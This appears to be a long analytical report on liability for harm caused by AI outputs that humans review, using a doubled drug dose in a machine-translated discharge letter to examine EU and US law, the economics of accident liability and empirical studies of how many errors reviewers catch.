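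Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns insurers that a defect in a widely used model may affect thousands of users at once and stay hidden until losses have appeared in many places. The developer can collect reports from every customer, so it is better placed than any one hospital to notice the pattern.

Victims would also struggle to prove that a developer was careless. The patient who took the double dose would need to know how the developer chose its training data, which tests it ran and what it did about the results, and the developer holds all of this evidence. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness.

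Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI is similar enough to ordinary products that existing law needs only limited changes. He suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This classification matters in American law because a manufacturer is generally liable for a product that departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is hard to do for a language model.

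### How the EU's Product Liability Directive works

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Software is a product under the Directive, including AI systems that customers use online. The hospital's translation service would therefore qualify, though it probably falls outside the English Act of 1987. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. They also do not cover services as such, including the translator's review.

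A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents it as its own by putting its name on it. If the language model inside a translation system causes the defect, the model's developer is liable alongside the company that built the system, and the patient may recover the whole loss from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

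Deployers can also count as manufacturers. A hospital does if it builds a translation tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a purchased system without the developer's consent and then puts it into service.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented the product and how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A developer should therefore expect some reviewers to be tired or distracted. A warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

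Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents or present technical material in an understandable form. Because this duty applies to defendants, a patient who sued only the developer would need some other rule to obtain the hospital's record of how long the translator spent on her letter.

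*Presumptions.* The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume that a product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- the defendant failed to disclose evidence as required;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm.

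Courts must also presume that a proven defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Proving that the developer itself didn't know about the defect is not enough. Manufacturers can usually also argue that a defect arose after they sold the product, but not if it came from software or updates still under their control. A company that runs its translation system online would therefore find it hard to blame a later update.

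The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. Only people, not companies, can claim. They cannot claim for financial loss or discrimination alone, which excludes many of the errors that reviewers approve.

| Error that a reviewer approved | Main harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
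|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a translated letter | Serious bleed | Yes, if the system was defective |
| Tumour missed by a scan-reading tool | Worse illness | Yes, if the tool was defective |
| Invented case in a legal brief | Lost claim and legal costs | No |
| Wrong fraud-risk score | Lost benefits | No |
| Biased ranking of job applicants | Discrimination | No |

### When the new rules apply

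Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules covered only those placed on the market before that date, so neither applied to products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so the new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December onwards.

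A translation system that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it substantially. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger. An update that adds medical translation to a tool for holiday phrases might qualify, but one that corrects a few grammatical errors would not. Patients may therefore have to rely on the old rules for years.

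Member states have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, although the rest of the UK need not.

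The delay matters because a directive does not directly bind private companies. A patient in a country that misses the deadline could not sue a developer under the Directive. She could ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state.

National laws may also differ slightly. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was impossible to discover. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would let courts presume a defect or causation more easily, but Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this wording.

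### The doubled dose under the Directive

The Directive does not apply in England, so suppose the discharge letter came from a hospital in Dublin. Suppose also that the developer launched its system in 2027, after Ireland had implemented the Directive.

The developer might argue that the wrong dose is information and therefore not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. Under the 1985 rules, the court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

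The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed what its columnist had written, whereas the software turned "one" into "two" while doing the job its developer sold it for. The Directive's preamble says that software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient's reading seems better, because the opposite reading would exclude most text-producing AI systems. But no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

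The patient would then have to show that the system was defective. Nobody can expect a translation system never to make a mistake, so a court would probably consider how often it gets doses wrong and how the developer marketed it. One wrong dose in ten million might be acceptable, but one in 200 would be hard to defend in a product advertised for discharge letters, especially if a simple automatic comparison of the numbers would have caught the errors. She could also argue that the doubled dose was an obvious malfunction, though it is less obvious than the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle.

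If the system was defective, the translator's mistake would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes full compensation even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. The developer could then try to recover the translator's share under national law. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone she is responsible for, could reduce her compensation.

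The developer could still mention the human check when arguing about how safe its system had to be.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made negligence claims easier, including those against deployers and those for harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered the developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output.

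The proposal would have done less for people harmed by outputs that a human had approved. According to its preamble, the law did not need to cover damage caused by a person's assessment and later action if the AI system had only given that person information or advice. An official who considered a fraud-risk score before refusing benefits would fit that description, and a translator who approved a draft might too. A claimant could have argued that the reviewer had assessed nothing, but would have needed evidence of how the review worked. The exclusion might have encouraged deployers to add a nominal review.

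The withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive left a gap for people harmed by fully automated decisions and for those with financial losses. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses this gap and the case for new legislation. The debate now also covers AI agents that cause harm during testing, before any commercial use.

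Members of the Parliament's governing majority disagreed about this in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists called the withdrawal a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. However, someone who has lost benefits because of a wrong score cannot claim damages under that Act.

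### Developer liability in the United States

The United States has no national product liability law like the Directive. State law governs most of these claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A developer of translation software could use this distinction in its defense, much as it could the EU's exclusion of information.

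California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer of the translation system could not avoid liability by saying that the model chose the wrong number on its own. But the law does not make developers strictly liable. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else, such as the translator, was at fault.

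The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and allowing federal claims against developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. Deployers could also be liable, for instance if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill takes the opposite approach to the RISE Act. Each will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a separate bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

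*Mobley v. Workday* could make developers liable for discrimination, which the EU Directive does not cover. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected each time. He claims that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He sued Workday, although the employers made the hiring decisions.

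In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had given the software part of their usual job of rejecting candidates. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

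The agency argument is strongest when the software rejects people before a recruiter sees their applications. If a recruiter read every application and could easily ignore the software's ranking, Workday could more plausibly argue that it had only supplied a tool. That defence would be weaker if the recruiter approved every ranking without reading the applications, though Mobley's lawyers would need evidence of this.

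### The learned intermediary doctrine

The learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, lets drug manufacturers warn doctors instead of patients. If a company tells doctors that a drug can cause bleeding and a doctor prescribes it without mentioning the risk, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually has none against the company for failing to warn her. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk for her. Courts also apply the doctrine to many medical devices.

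The developer of a scan-reading tool could try to use the same defence. Suppose it warns radiologists that the tool often misses small tumours near the ribs, and a radiologist relies on it there anyway. The developer would have a good argument that it had met its duty to warn the patient. But the doctrine concerns only the duty to warn, so it would not protect the developer from a claim that the tool was badly designed. It also would not excuse a warning too vague to help the radiologist.

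Courts have also made exceptions to the doctrine. In 1999, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply it fully to drugs that manufacturers advertise directly to patients. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court made it easier for patients to prove that an inadequate warning had harmed them. A patient can do so by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it.

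The law is unsettled on how far the doctrine extends to AI software. It fits a doctor who decides whether to trust a diagnostic tool for a particular patient. But the translator of the discharge letter makes no treatment decisions and never speaks to the patient, and a junior benefits official may have to use a scoring system regardless of its developer's warnings. Neither has the independent choice that makes it reasonable to rely on a doctor.

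### Objections to developer liability

The EU Directive's test of defectiveness includes reasonably foreseeable use, and the Directive does not make developers pay for all the harm their models contribute to. There would be a strong objection to such broad liability, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test it for every possible use. But a developer can easily foresee that people will translate medical letters. It would have a much better defence if a hospital fed the translated text directly into a drug pump, because that use is harder to foresee.

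The developer of the underlying model also has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the product built around it. For example, the translation company might have instructed the model to shorten every sentence, which caused it to leave out doses. The patient could then claim against the translation company, while the developer could argue that the model itself had worked properly.

Developers may also say that they sell drafts and that human review is the intended safeguard. Review works well for errors that reviewers will almost certainly notice, so a system that sometimes produces a garbled sentence may be safe enough when used by a competent translator. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence is harder to notice. A developer that tells customers to check everything but does not highlight the numbers is relying on reviewers to do a job that its software could make much easier.

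The objection is fairer when a hospital agrees to arrange a review and then sends out the letters unchecked. Under the Directive, the patient could still recover everything from the developer of a defective system. The developer would then have to pursue the hospital for the hospital's share, and would bear the loss if it couldn't recover the money. That seems acceptable with a large hospital, but a developer may recover very little from an uninsured freelancer.

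Finally, liability may slow the release of useful tools. If machine translation saves a hospital £20 a letter and the developer expects to pay £2 a letter in compensation, the developer can add £2 to the price and the hospital will still save £18. The developer of a free translation app has no price to raise, so it might block medical texts, leaving patients with letters they cannot read. Herbosch lists benefits to people other than the developer as one of the few features of AI that may justify adjusting the usual rules.

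The Directive makes a narrower concession to small software companies. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software proves defective. An injured patient can still sue either of them.

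## Which division of liability gives the best incentives

The developer, the hospital and the translator could each have taken precautions against the wrong dose, but every precaution takes money or time. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and preventing them.

### When two parties can each prevent an accident

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard analysis. Suppose two parties spend x₁ and x₂ on care, and an accident that causes harm h happens with probability P, which falls as either of them spends more. The aim is to minimise

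x₁ + x₂ + P(x₁, x₂) × h.

Suppose wrong doses cause an expected loss of £40 a letter. The developer could remove £10 of this by spending £6 a letter on better testing, and the hospital could remove another £10 by spending £6 on a longer check. Both are worth doing. If the hospital bears the whole loss, it will pay for the longer check, but the developer won't pay for better testing because it would save nothing. If the developer bears the whole loss, the hospital has no reason to pay for the check. If they split the loss equally, neither will pay, because each would spend £6 to save £5.

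Each party has the right incentive only if it faces the whole loss, but the parties' shares can only add up to 100%. Shavell shows that strict liability therefore cannot make two independent parties both take the right amount of care, whereas negligence can. Under negligence, if the developer has been careful and the hospital has not, the hospital alone pays. Skipping the check would save the hospital £6 a letter but expose it to £30 in expected damages, so it pays for the check, and the developer reasons in the same way. When both are careful, however, neither is liable, and patients bear the remaining £20 of expected loss.

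Negligence also works only for precautions that a court can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror, and a translator's attention is just as hard to observe. Strict liability would give the translator a reason to concentrate even though nobody could prove a lapse. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful people were, people tend to take more care than is worthwhile to avoid being found negligent. Under negligence, a careful hospital also pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it has too little reason to limit how many letters it translates by machine. Shavell had analysed this problem earlier in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

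Some earlier writers wanted to hold liable whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this rule assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. That may be true of wrong numbers in a translation, if software can find them all, but it is less true of ambiguous phrases, where a better system and a careful translator would each prevent some errors the other would miss.

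*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to AI and concludes that current law exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. This criticism is strongest for lost benefits and other purely financial losses, which the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover.

### Users who cannot pay

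A developer can have a reason to improve its product even if nobody can sue it. Hay and Spier (2005) conclude in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that making only the user liable is the best rule when users can see how safe a product is before they buy it and can pay for any harm they cause with it. Users then take care and pay more for safer products, so manufacturers profit from making them.

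This fails if users cannot pay. A freelance translator with £20,000 in savings can lose only £20,000, even if the patient's injury costs £200,000. The translator will therefore take too little care and have too little reason to pay for better software. Hay and Spier propose that the user should pay as much as they can and the manufacturer the rest, so here the software's developer would pay £180,000. The translator could still lose everything they own, and the developer would have a reason to improve the software.

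However, careful customers may pay for the harm careless ones cause. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make, 99% of customers cause no harm, and the other 1% cause $300 of harm each. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the harm, the price rises to $13. Harmless customers who value the product at $12.99 stop buying it, and the price then rises to $310 for the harmful customers who remain. A developer that had to cover the errors of careless translation agencies could lose its careful clients in the same way, unless it could identify them and charge them less.

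### A model of AI developers and operators

Buyers often cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this problem with a developer and an operator, who buys the AI system, checks its output and makes the decision. A revised version (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes the operator as an expert, such as a physician or a lawyer.

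The operator chooses between a safe activity, which yields nothing, and a risky one, which yields V but has a probability q of causing someone else a harm of size H. A doctor, for instance, might choose between an established drug and surgery. With probability p, the AI system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right only half the time. A system with p = 0.90 is therefore right 95% of the time.

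The model runs as follows:

1. The developer privately invests in raising reliability from a publicly known baseline, p₀, to p, and sets a price.
2. The operator decides whether to buy the system.
3. If the operator buys it, the system makes a recommendation. The operator may spend k on checking it. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.
4. The operator chooses an activity, and whoever is liable pays for any harm.

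An operator who finds a hallucination learns to ignore the recommendation but not which activity is right. If harm occurs, the operator suffers a reputational loss, d, whoever pays the damages. Under developer liability, the developer pays only if the operator followed a recommendation to choose the risky activity.

### What a check is worth to the operator

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from De Chiara and colleagues. Let V = 10, H = 100, q = 0.2, m = 0.8 and d = 0. Without advice, the risky activity is a bad choice because it yields 10 but causes an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Suppose the system recommends the activity and p = 0.90.

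1. The probability that the system is hallucinating, given this recommendation, is (1 − p) / [(1 + p)(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = 0.10 / 1.54, or about 0.065.
2. A check exposes four in five hallucinations, so the probability of finding one is 0.8 × 0.065, or about 0.052.
3. A liable operator who finds one drops the activity and so avoids an expected net loss of 20 − 10 = 10.
4. The check is therefore worth 0.052 × 10, or about 0.52.

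At p = 0.99, the probability in the first step falls to 0.01 / 1.594, or about 0.0063, and the check is worth only about 0.05. If a check costs 0.2, a liable operator will check at p = 0.90 but not at p = 0.99. Both decisions are also right for society, because this operator bears the full cost of checking and of any harm. De Chiara and colleagues prove that, in their model, operator liability always gives the right incentive to check.

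An operator who is not liable earns 10 from the risky activity whether or not the system was hallucinating, so checking for hallucinations is worth nothing to them.

When liability is shared, the operator's incentive to check falls by a larger proportion than their share of the damages. If they have to pay half the damages, going ahead after finding a hallucination costs them 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, exactly what the activity pays. They then have no reason to change their decision, so the check is again worth nothing. With a three-quarters share, the check is worth 0.26, half its full value.

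*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a new Colorado law that divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers important decisions that automated systems materially influence. Dividing liability this way could preserve more of the incentive to check than a fixed split would, because a deployer that checks properly can reduce its own share.

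Concern for their reputation can make operators check an AI system's recommendations even when the developer pays for any harm. De Chiara and colleagues show that when operators care about their reputation, protecting them from liability can make them either more or less willing to use the system. A protected operator may find it worth checking the recommendation and taking the risk when the system is too unreliable for a liable operator to use. In other cases, a protected operator avoids the system to protect their reputation because they know they won't check, although a liable operator would have used it and checked.

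### The developer's incentive to improve accuracy

In this model, operator liability gives the developer no reason to invest, so p stays at p₀. Buyers cannot see the investment, so they will not pay more for it, and the developer does not pay for the harm that the investment would prevent.

Under developer liability, the developer invests until further improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. In the example, each additional percentage point of reliability saves 0.10 per use if nobody checks, but only 0.02 if operators check and catch 80% of hallucinations. Better reviewers can therefore lead developers to build less reliable systems, and De Chiara and colleagues show that reliability can fall further than is good for society.

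Which of the two rules is better depends on how much the developer would improve the system. At p = 0.90, the risky activity causes harm in 1% of uses if nobody checks and 0.2% if operators do. If liability led the developer to raise p to 0.99, the rate without checks would be 0.1%. If it raised p only to 0.92, the rate without checks would be 0.8%, four times the rate at p = 0.90 with checks.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it makes operators check, the checks are worth their cost, and the system's baseline reliability is in a middle range. If baseline reliability is very low, nobody uses the system under either rule. If it is high enough, developer liability is always better.

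Developer liability can become the better rule while checks are still useful. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their result with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, operator liability is better under their formulas when p₀ is between about 0.14 and 0.65. A liable operator would keep checking until p₀ reached about 0.89, but above 0.65 the developer's improvements are worth more than the checks.

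An improvement in an AI system can increase harm if it leads the operator to stop checking. Suppose the operator in the earlier example is not liable but would lose 70 in reputation if harm occurred. At p = 0.90, a check is worth 0.21 to them, just more than its cost of 0.2. At p = 0.92, it is worth 0.16, so they stop checking, and the rate of harm rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. A liable operator with the same reputation at stake would value the check at about 1.0 and continue. Progress in AI can therefore end checking too early under developer liability, though not under operator liability in this model.

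### Making the developer liable only if the operator checks

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise: the operator is liable unless they checked the recommendation, in which case the developer is. This gives the operator a reason to check and the developer a reason to improve the system. If courts can verify that a check took place, making only the operator liable can be better only if all of these conditions hold:

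- checks are worth their cost;
- baseline reliability is in the middle range where a liable operator would check;
- the operator's reputation is too weak a motive to influence the decision;
- courts cannot verify what the check found.

These conditions may often hold, because it is hard to prove what a reviewer found and many reviewers are not well known enough to have much reputation to lose.

The compromise can also encourage too much checking. The table shows what a check is worth to the operator in the original example, before subtracting its cost.

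| Who is liable | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| The developer | 0 | 0 |
| The developer, if the operator proves the check and its result | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| The developer, if the operator proves only that a check took place | 1.30 | 0.13 |

In the third row, the check is worth more to the operator than to society because it also makes the developer pay for any hallucination that the operator missed. In the last row, the operator has the strongest incentive to check, but would choose the risky activity even after finding a hallucination because the developer would pay for the harm. The check would cost the operator 0.2 without making the public any safer.

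The compromise also fails for very reliable systems. Operators stop checking them, so the developer is not liable and has no reason to improve them further.

### How realistic the assumptions are

*Accuracy that buyers cannot see.* If buyers could see how reliable each system was, operator liability would give developers and operators the right incentives, as user liability does in Hay and Spier's model when users can pay for the harm they cause. Published error rates would therefore strengthen the case for operator liability, provided buyers understood and believed them.

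*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Full user liability is best if users judge an algorithm's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, they put too little effort into their own judgement, and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake. Making the manufacturer bear part of the liability can then improve the algorithm and, under some conditions, increase the user's effort. In the numerical example, an operator who thinks p is 0.99 when it is really 0.90 would value a check at 0.05 instead of 0.52, and would skip it despite being fully liable.

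*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) found that a negligence rule generally gives the best result when courts can use it. Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model rules negligence out by assuming that nobody can observe how hard a user thinks. Reviews of AI outputs fall between these two cases. A log showing that the translator approved a two-page letter after eight seconds is good evidence of carelessness. If the translator spent ten minutes on the letter, though, the log can't show whether they were paying attention.

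Deployers and developers usually control these logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral if one of these companies controlled the logging. This seems right, because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping no records.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay for the harm in full, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if one could not. In the numerical example, an operator with assets of only 50 has no incentive to check, just like one who is liable for half the loss. Liability insurance would help to compensate victims, but could further weaken the operator's incentive if premiums did not depend on how well the operator checked.

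*Benefits to others.* A hospital that discovers a new kind of translation error could help every other hospital that uses the system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers do too little checking partly because each pays the full cost of its checking but receives only a small part of the benefit. Operator liability gives a hospital a reason to prevent harm to its own patients, but not to share what it has learned.

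The model assumes that reviewers cannot correct the errors they find. This fits a recommendation better than a draft translation, because a translator who finds a wrong number can correct it from the source text. Checking is therefore more valuable in translation than the model implies, which strengthens the case for giving translators and their employers a reason to check. The model also treats m as a known number, but experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

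### When someone else sets the reviewer's workload

The operator in this model buys the AI system, decides how much to check, receives the payoff and may have to pay for the harm. A benefits office divides these roles between its managers, who set the caseload, and the official who signs.

The official's employer therefore largely determines how many errors the official can catch. Suppose that in the numerical example a ten-minute check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations, while a two-minute check costs 0.04 and exposes 20%. At p = 0.90, the longer check has a net benefit of 0.32 and the shorter one 0.09, so a liable employer would allow ten minutes. If the official is liable instead and the employer allows only two minutes, the official cannot do the longer check, even under the threat of damages.

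Personal liability could also make the official too cautious. An official on a fixed salary receives none of the payoff of 10 but would face an expected liability of 1.30 for following an unchecked recommendation at p = 0.90. Even after a ten-minute check that found nothing wrong, they would be safer choosing the other activity.

The employer is therefore a better match for the operator in the model. Shavell's two main reasons for making employers liable for their employees' wrongs are that employers often know more about how to reduce the risk and can usually pay more. They can train staff, buy safer equipment or stop an activity. Hay and Spier note that employers can supervise and dismiss workers, while manufacturers usually cannot control how customers use a product. A benefits office, for example, could have a second official re-examine a sample of approved cases, and so learn more about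 the quality of its checks than a court could from one disputed decision.

The freelance translator falls between the official and the operator, because the hospital sets the fee and deadline but the translator can refuse the job. Making the hospital liable to the patient gives it a reason to pay for enough time. If the hospital can then recover some of the damages from a translator who had that time but did not compare the numbers, the translator has a reason to compare them.

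## How many errors human reviewers catch

The translator could have found the wrong dose by comparing the two letters. Blaming a doctor for an error that most careful doctors would also miss is harder to justify, and may not make the next patient safer. Researchers test which errors reviewers can catch by giving them texts or scans with known errors and counting how many they correct.

### Revision and post-editing

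Even professionals miss errors in short texts. Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară (2019), in *Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process*, had five professional translators and six trainees revise an English translation of a 298-word French financial report. It contained 33 errors, ten in accuracy and the rest in fluency or style. The revisers had both texts and up to 25 minutes but still left some errors in. Those who could also hear the French read aloud by a synthetic voice did better, especially on accuracy, though groups of five and six people are too small for firm conclusions. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked more at the translation than at the source, with or without the sound.

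Reading only the translation is risky because some errors, such as a doubled dose, can be found only by comparing it with the source. Ciobanu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which revisers who compared both texts did consistently better than those who read only the translation. That study described revision without the source as "even less helpful than no revision". They also cite an experiment with 16 professional translators in which comparing the texts did not take significantly longer than reading the translation alone.

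Mossop's survey *Empirical studies of revision* describes an older test by Krings that seems to contradict this. People in the test corrected almost 80% of the errors in machine translations without seeing the source text. But machine translation at the time made many gross errors, which readers can spot because the sentence makes no sense.

Post-editing can still produce better work than translating from scratch. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro (2022), in *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, gave 26 translators two English legal texts of about 250 words each, a workplace drug policy and an order releasing someone from custody. Each translator translated one into Spanish unaided and post-edited a Google Translate version of the other. The post-edited texts had an average of 14.5 errors, compared with 22.9 in the unaided translations. Post-editing also took about ten minutes less,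 although that difference could be due to chance. Neither experience nor qualifications made a significant difference to quality.

This is good evidence for having people and machines work together, especially because Google Translate still used an older statistical method that often produced clumsy grammar. It does not show how many of the machine's errors the translators caught. They missed some, including one in a sentence of the drug policy that said certain employees "shall be terminated". The system translated this with a Spanish phrase for bringing something to an end instead of the word for dismissal. Some post-editors accepted that phrase but rejected *convicta*, a more obviously wrong translation of "upon conviction". Two translators finished the policy in under 30 minutes with good marks, but errors they had kept from the machine's draft accounted for more than half of one translator's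 penalty points and all of the other's.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can direct post-editors, who correct machine translations, to likely errors. They planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, for example by deleting a "not" or changing a number. In the main test, 24 professionals post-edited the texts into Italian or Dutch. Six worked from plain drafts. The other 18 worked from drafts with suspicious words highlighted, and they corrected 16–20% more of the critical errors.

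Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. Developers who rely on customer feedback might therefore remove a feature that works. One type of highlighting, based on the translation model's own uncertainty, marked all 13 planted errors. But the researchers had written those errors themselves, so the model was likely to assign them a low probability. This highlighting might not mark a wrong dose that the model itself had produced with high confidence.

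Reviewers with different training also miss different things. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with language. After post-editing specialised texts, translators left 2.6 terminology errors per text and the experts left 1.6, but the experts were more likely to leave omissions and overly literal phrases. A hospital may therefore need a pharmacist to check the drug names in a translation as well as a translator to check the sentences.

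### Errors in fluent drafts

Recent models still make errors of meaning in fluent prose. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Among the translations it flagged as outliers, the most common major error was leaving something out or stopping early (52 cases, most by Grok 4.3). Some translations also reversed a negation or attributed an action to the wrong person. GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors among the flagged translations.

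A reviewer has to check the source to notice an omission, because an omission leaves no visible error in the text. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find for this reason.

It is less certain that fluency itself makes people more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly. A fair test would show reviewers the same dosing error in a polished draft and in a clumsy one. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's examples suggest that the clumsy draft would get more scrutiny, but those examples cover only a handful of phrases.

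### ChatGPT and the sworn-translator examination

Human review is harder to justify if the machine translates better than the reviewer. *Sztuczna inteligencja kontra kandydaci* (Gościński, 2026) compared two translations by ChatGPT-5 with 11 candidates' papers from Poland's January 2025 examination for sworn translators of English. ChatGPT-5 and the candidates translated the same press article about a dispute among Donald Trump's supporters over visas for skilled workers. The examiners chose the article to test general command of language, and its metaphors and complicated sentences might be expected to favour people.

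ChatGPT made no errors of meaning. Its mistakes were minor, such as a wrong case ending and a few awkward phrases. Seven of the 11 candidates misunderstood a quotation in which Elon Musk promised a fight fiercer than anyone could imagine. Several thought he meant a fight over something people could not understand. Only three understood "exhibit A" as the best proof of a claim, while others wrote the equivalent of "attachment A". One candidate wrote that Trump wanted to repeat a policy, although the article said he seemed to have changed his mind about it. Every candidate also made at least one serious language error.

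Gościński concludes that the AI would very probably pass this kind of task. The comparison is limited because it used one non-specialist text, and he marked the translations alone and not blind. The candidates, some of whom would not have qualified, had only paper dictionaries and four hours to translate this text and three others. The result is weak evidence about Polish court documents or rare languages, but it is now hard to assume that a qualified person's translation is safer than the AI's.

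If a draft is already very good, a reviewer's own mistakes can outweigh the corrections. Suppose ten drafts in 100 contain an error, and a reviewer corrects six of them but introduces errors into two others. Review then reduces the number of faulty drafts from ten to six. If a better system makes only two errors in 100 drafts, and the reviewer catches the same share and still adds two, the number rises from two to about three. This danger is realistic, since one of the fast post-editors in Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's experiment made 23 unnecessary changes and introduced a few errors.

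A reviewer can still be useful without writing better than the machine. Anyone who reads both languages can check that "one tablet" has not become two, and a reviewer can ask the hospital what an ambiguous abbreviation means. Reviewers of strong drafts could add more value by checking numbers, names, negations and omissions, and leaving the style alone. A sworn translator who certified such a check would be vouching for work they could do well.

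### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 such drafts. Four contained planted errors:

- a misspelt drug name;
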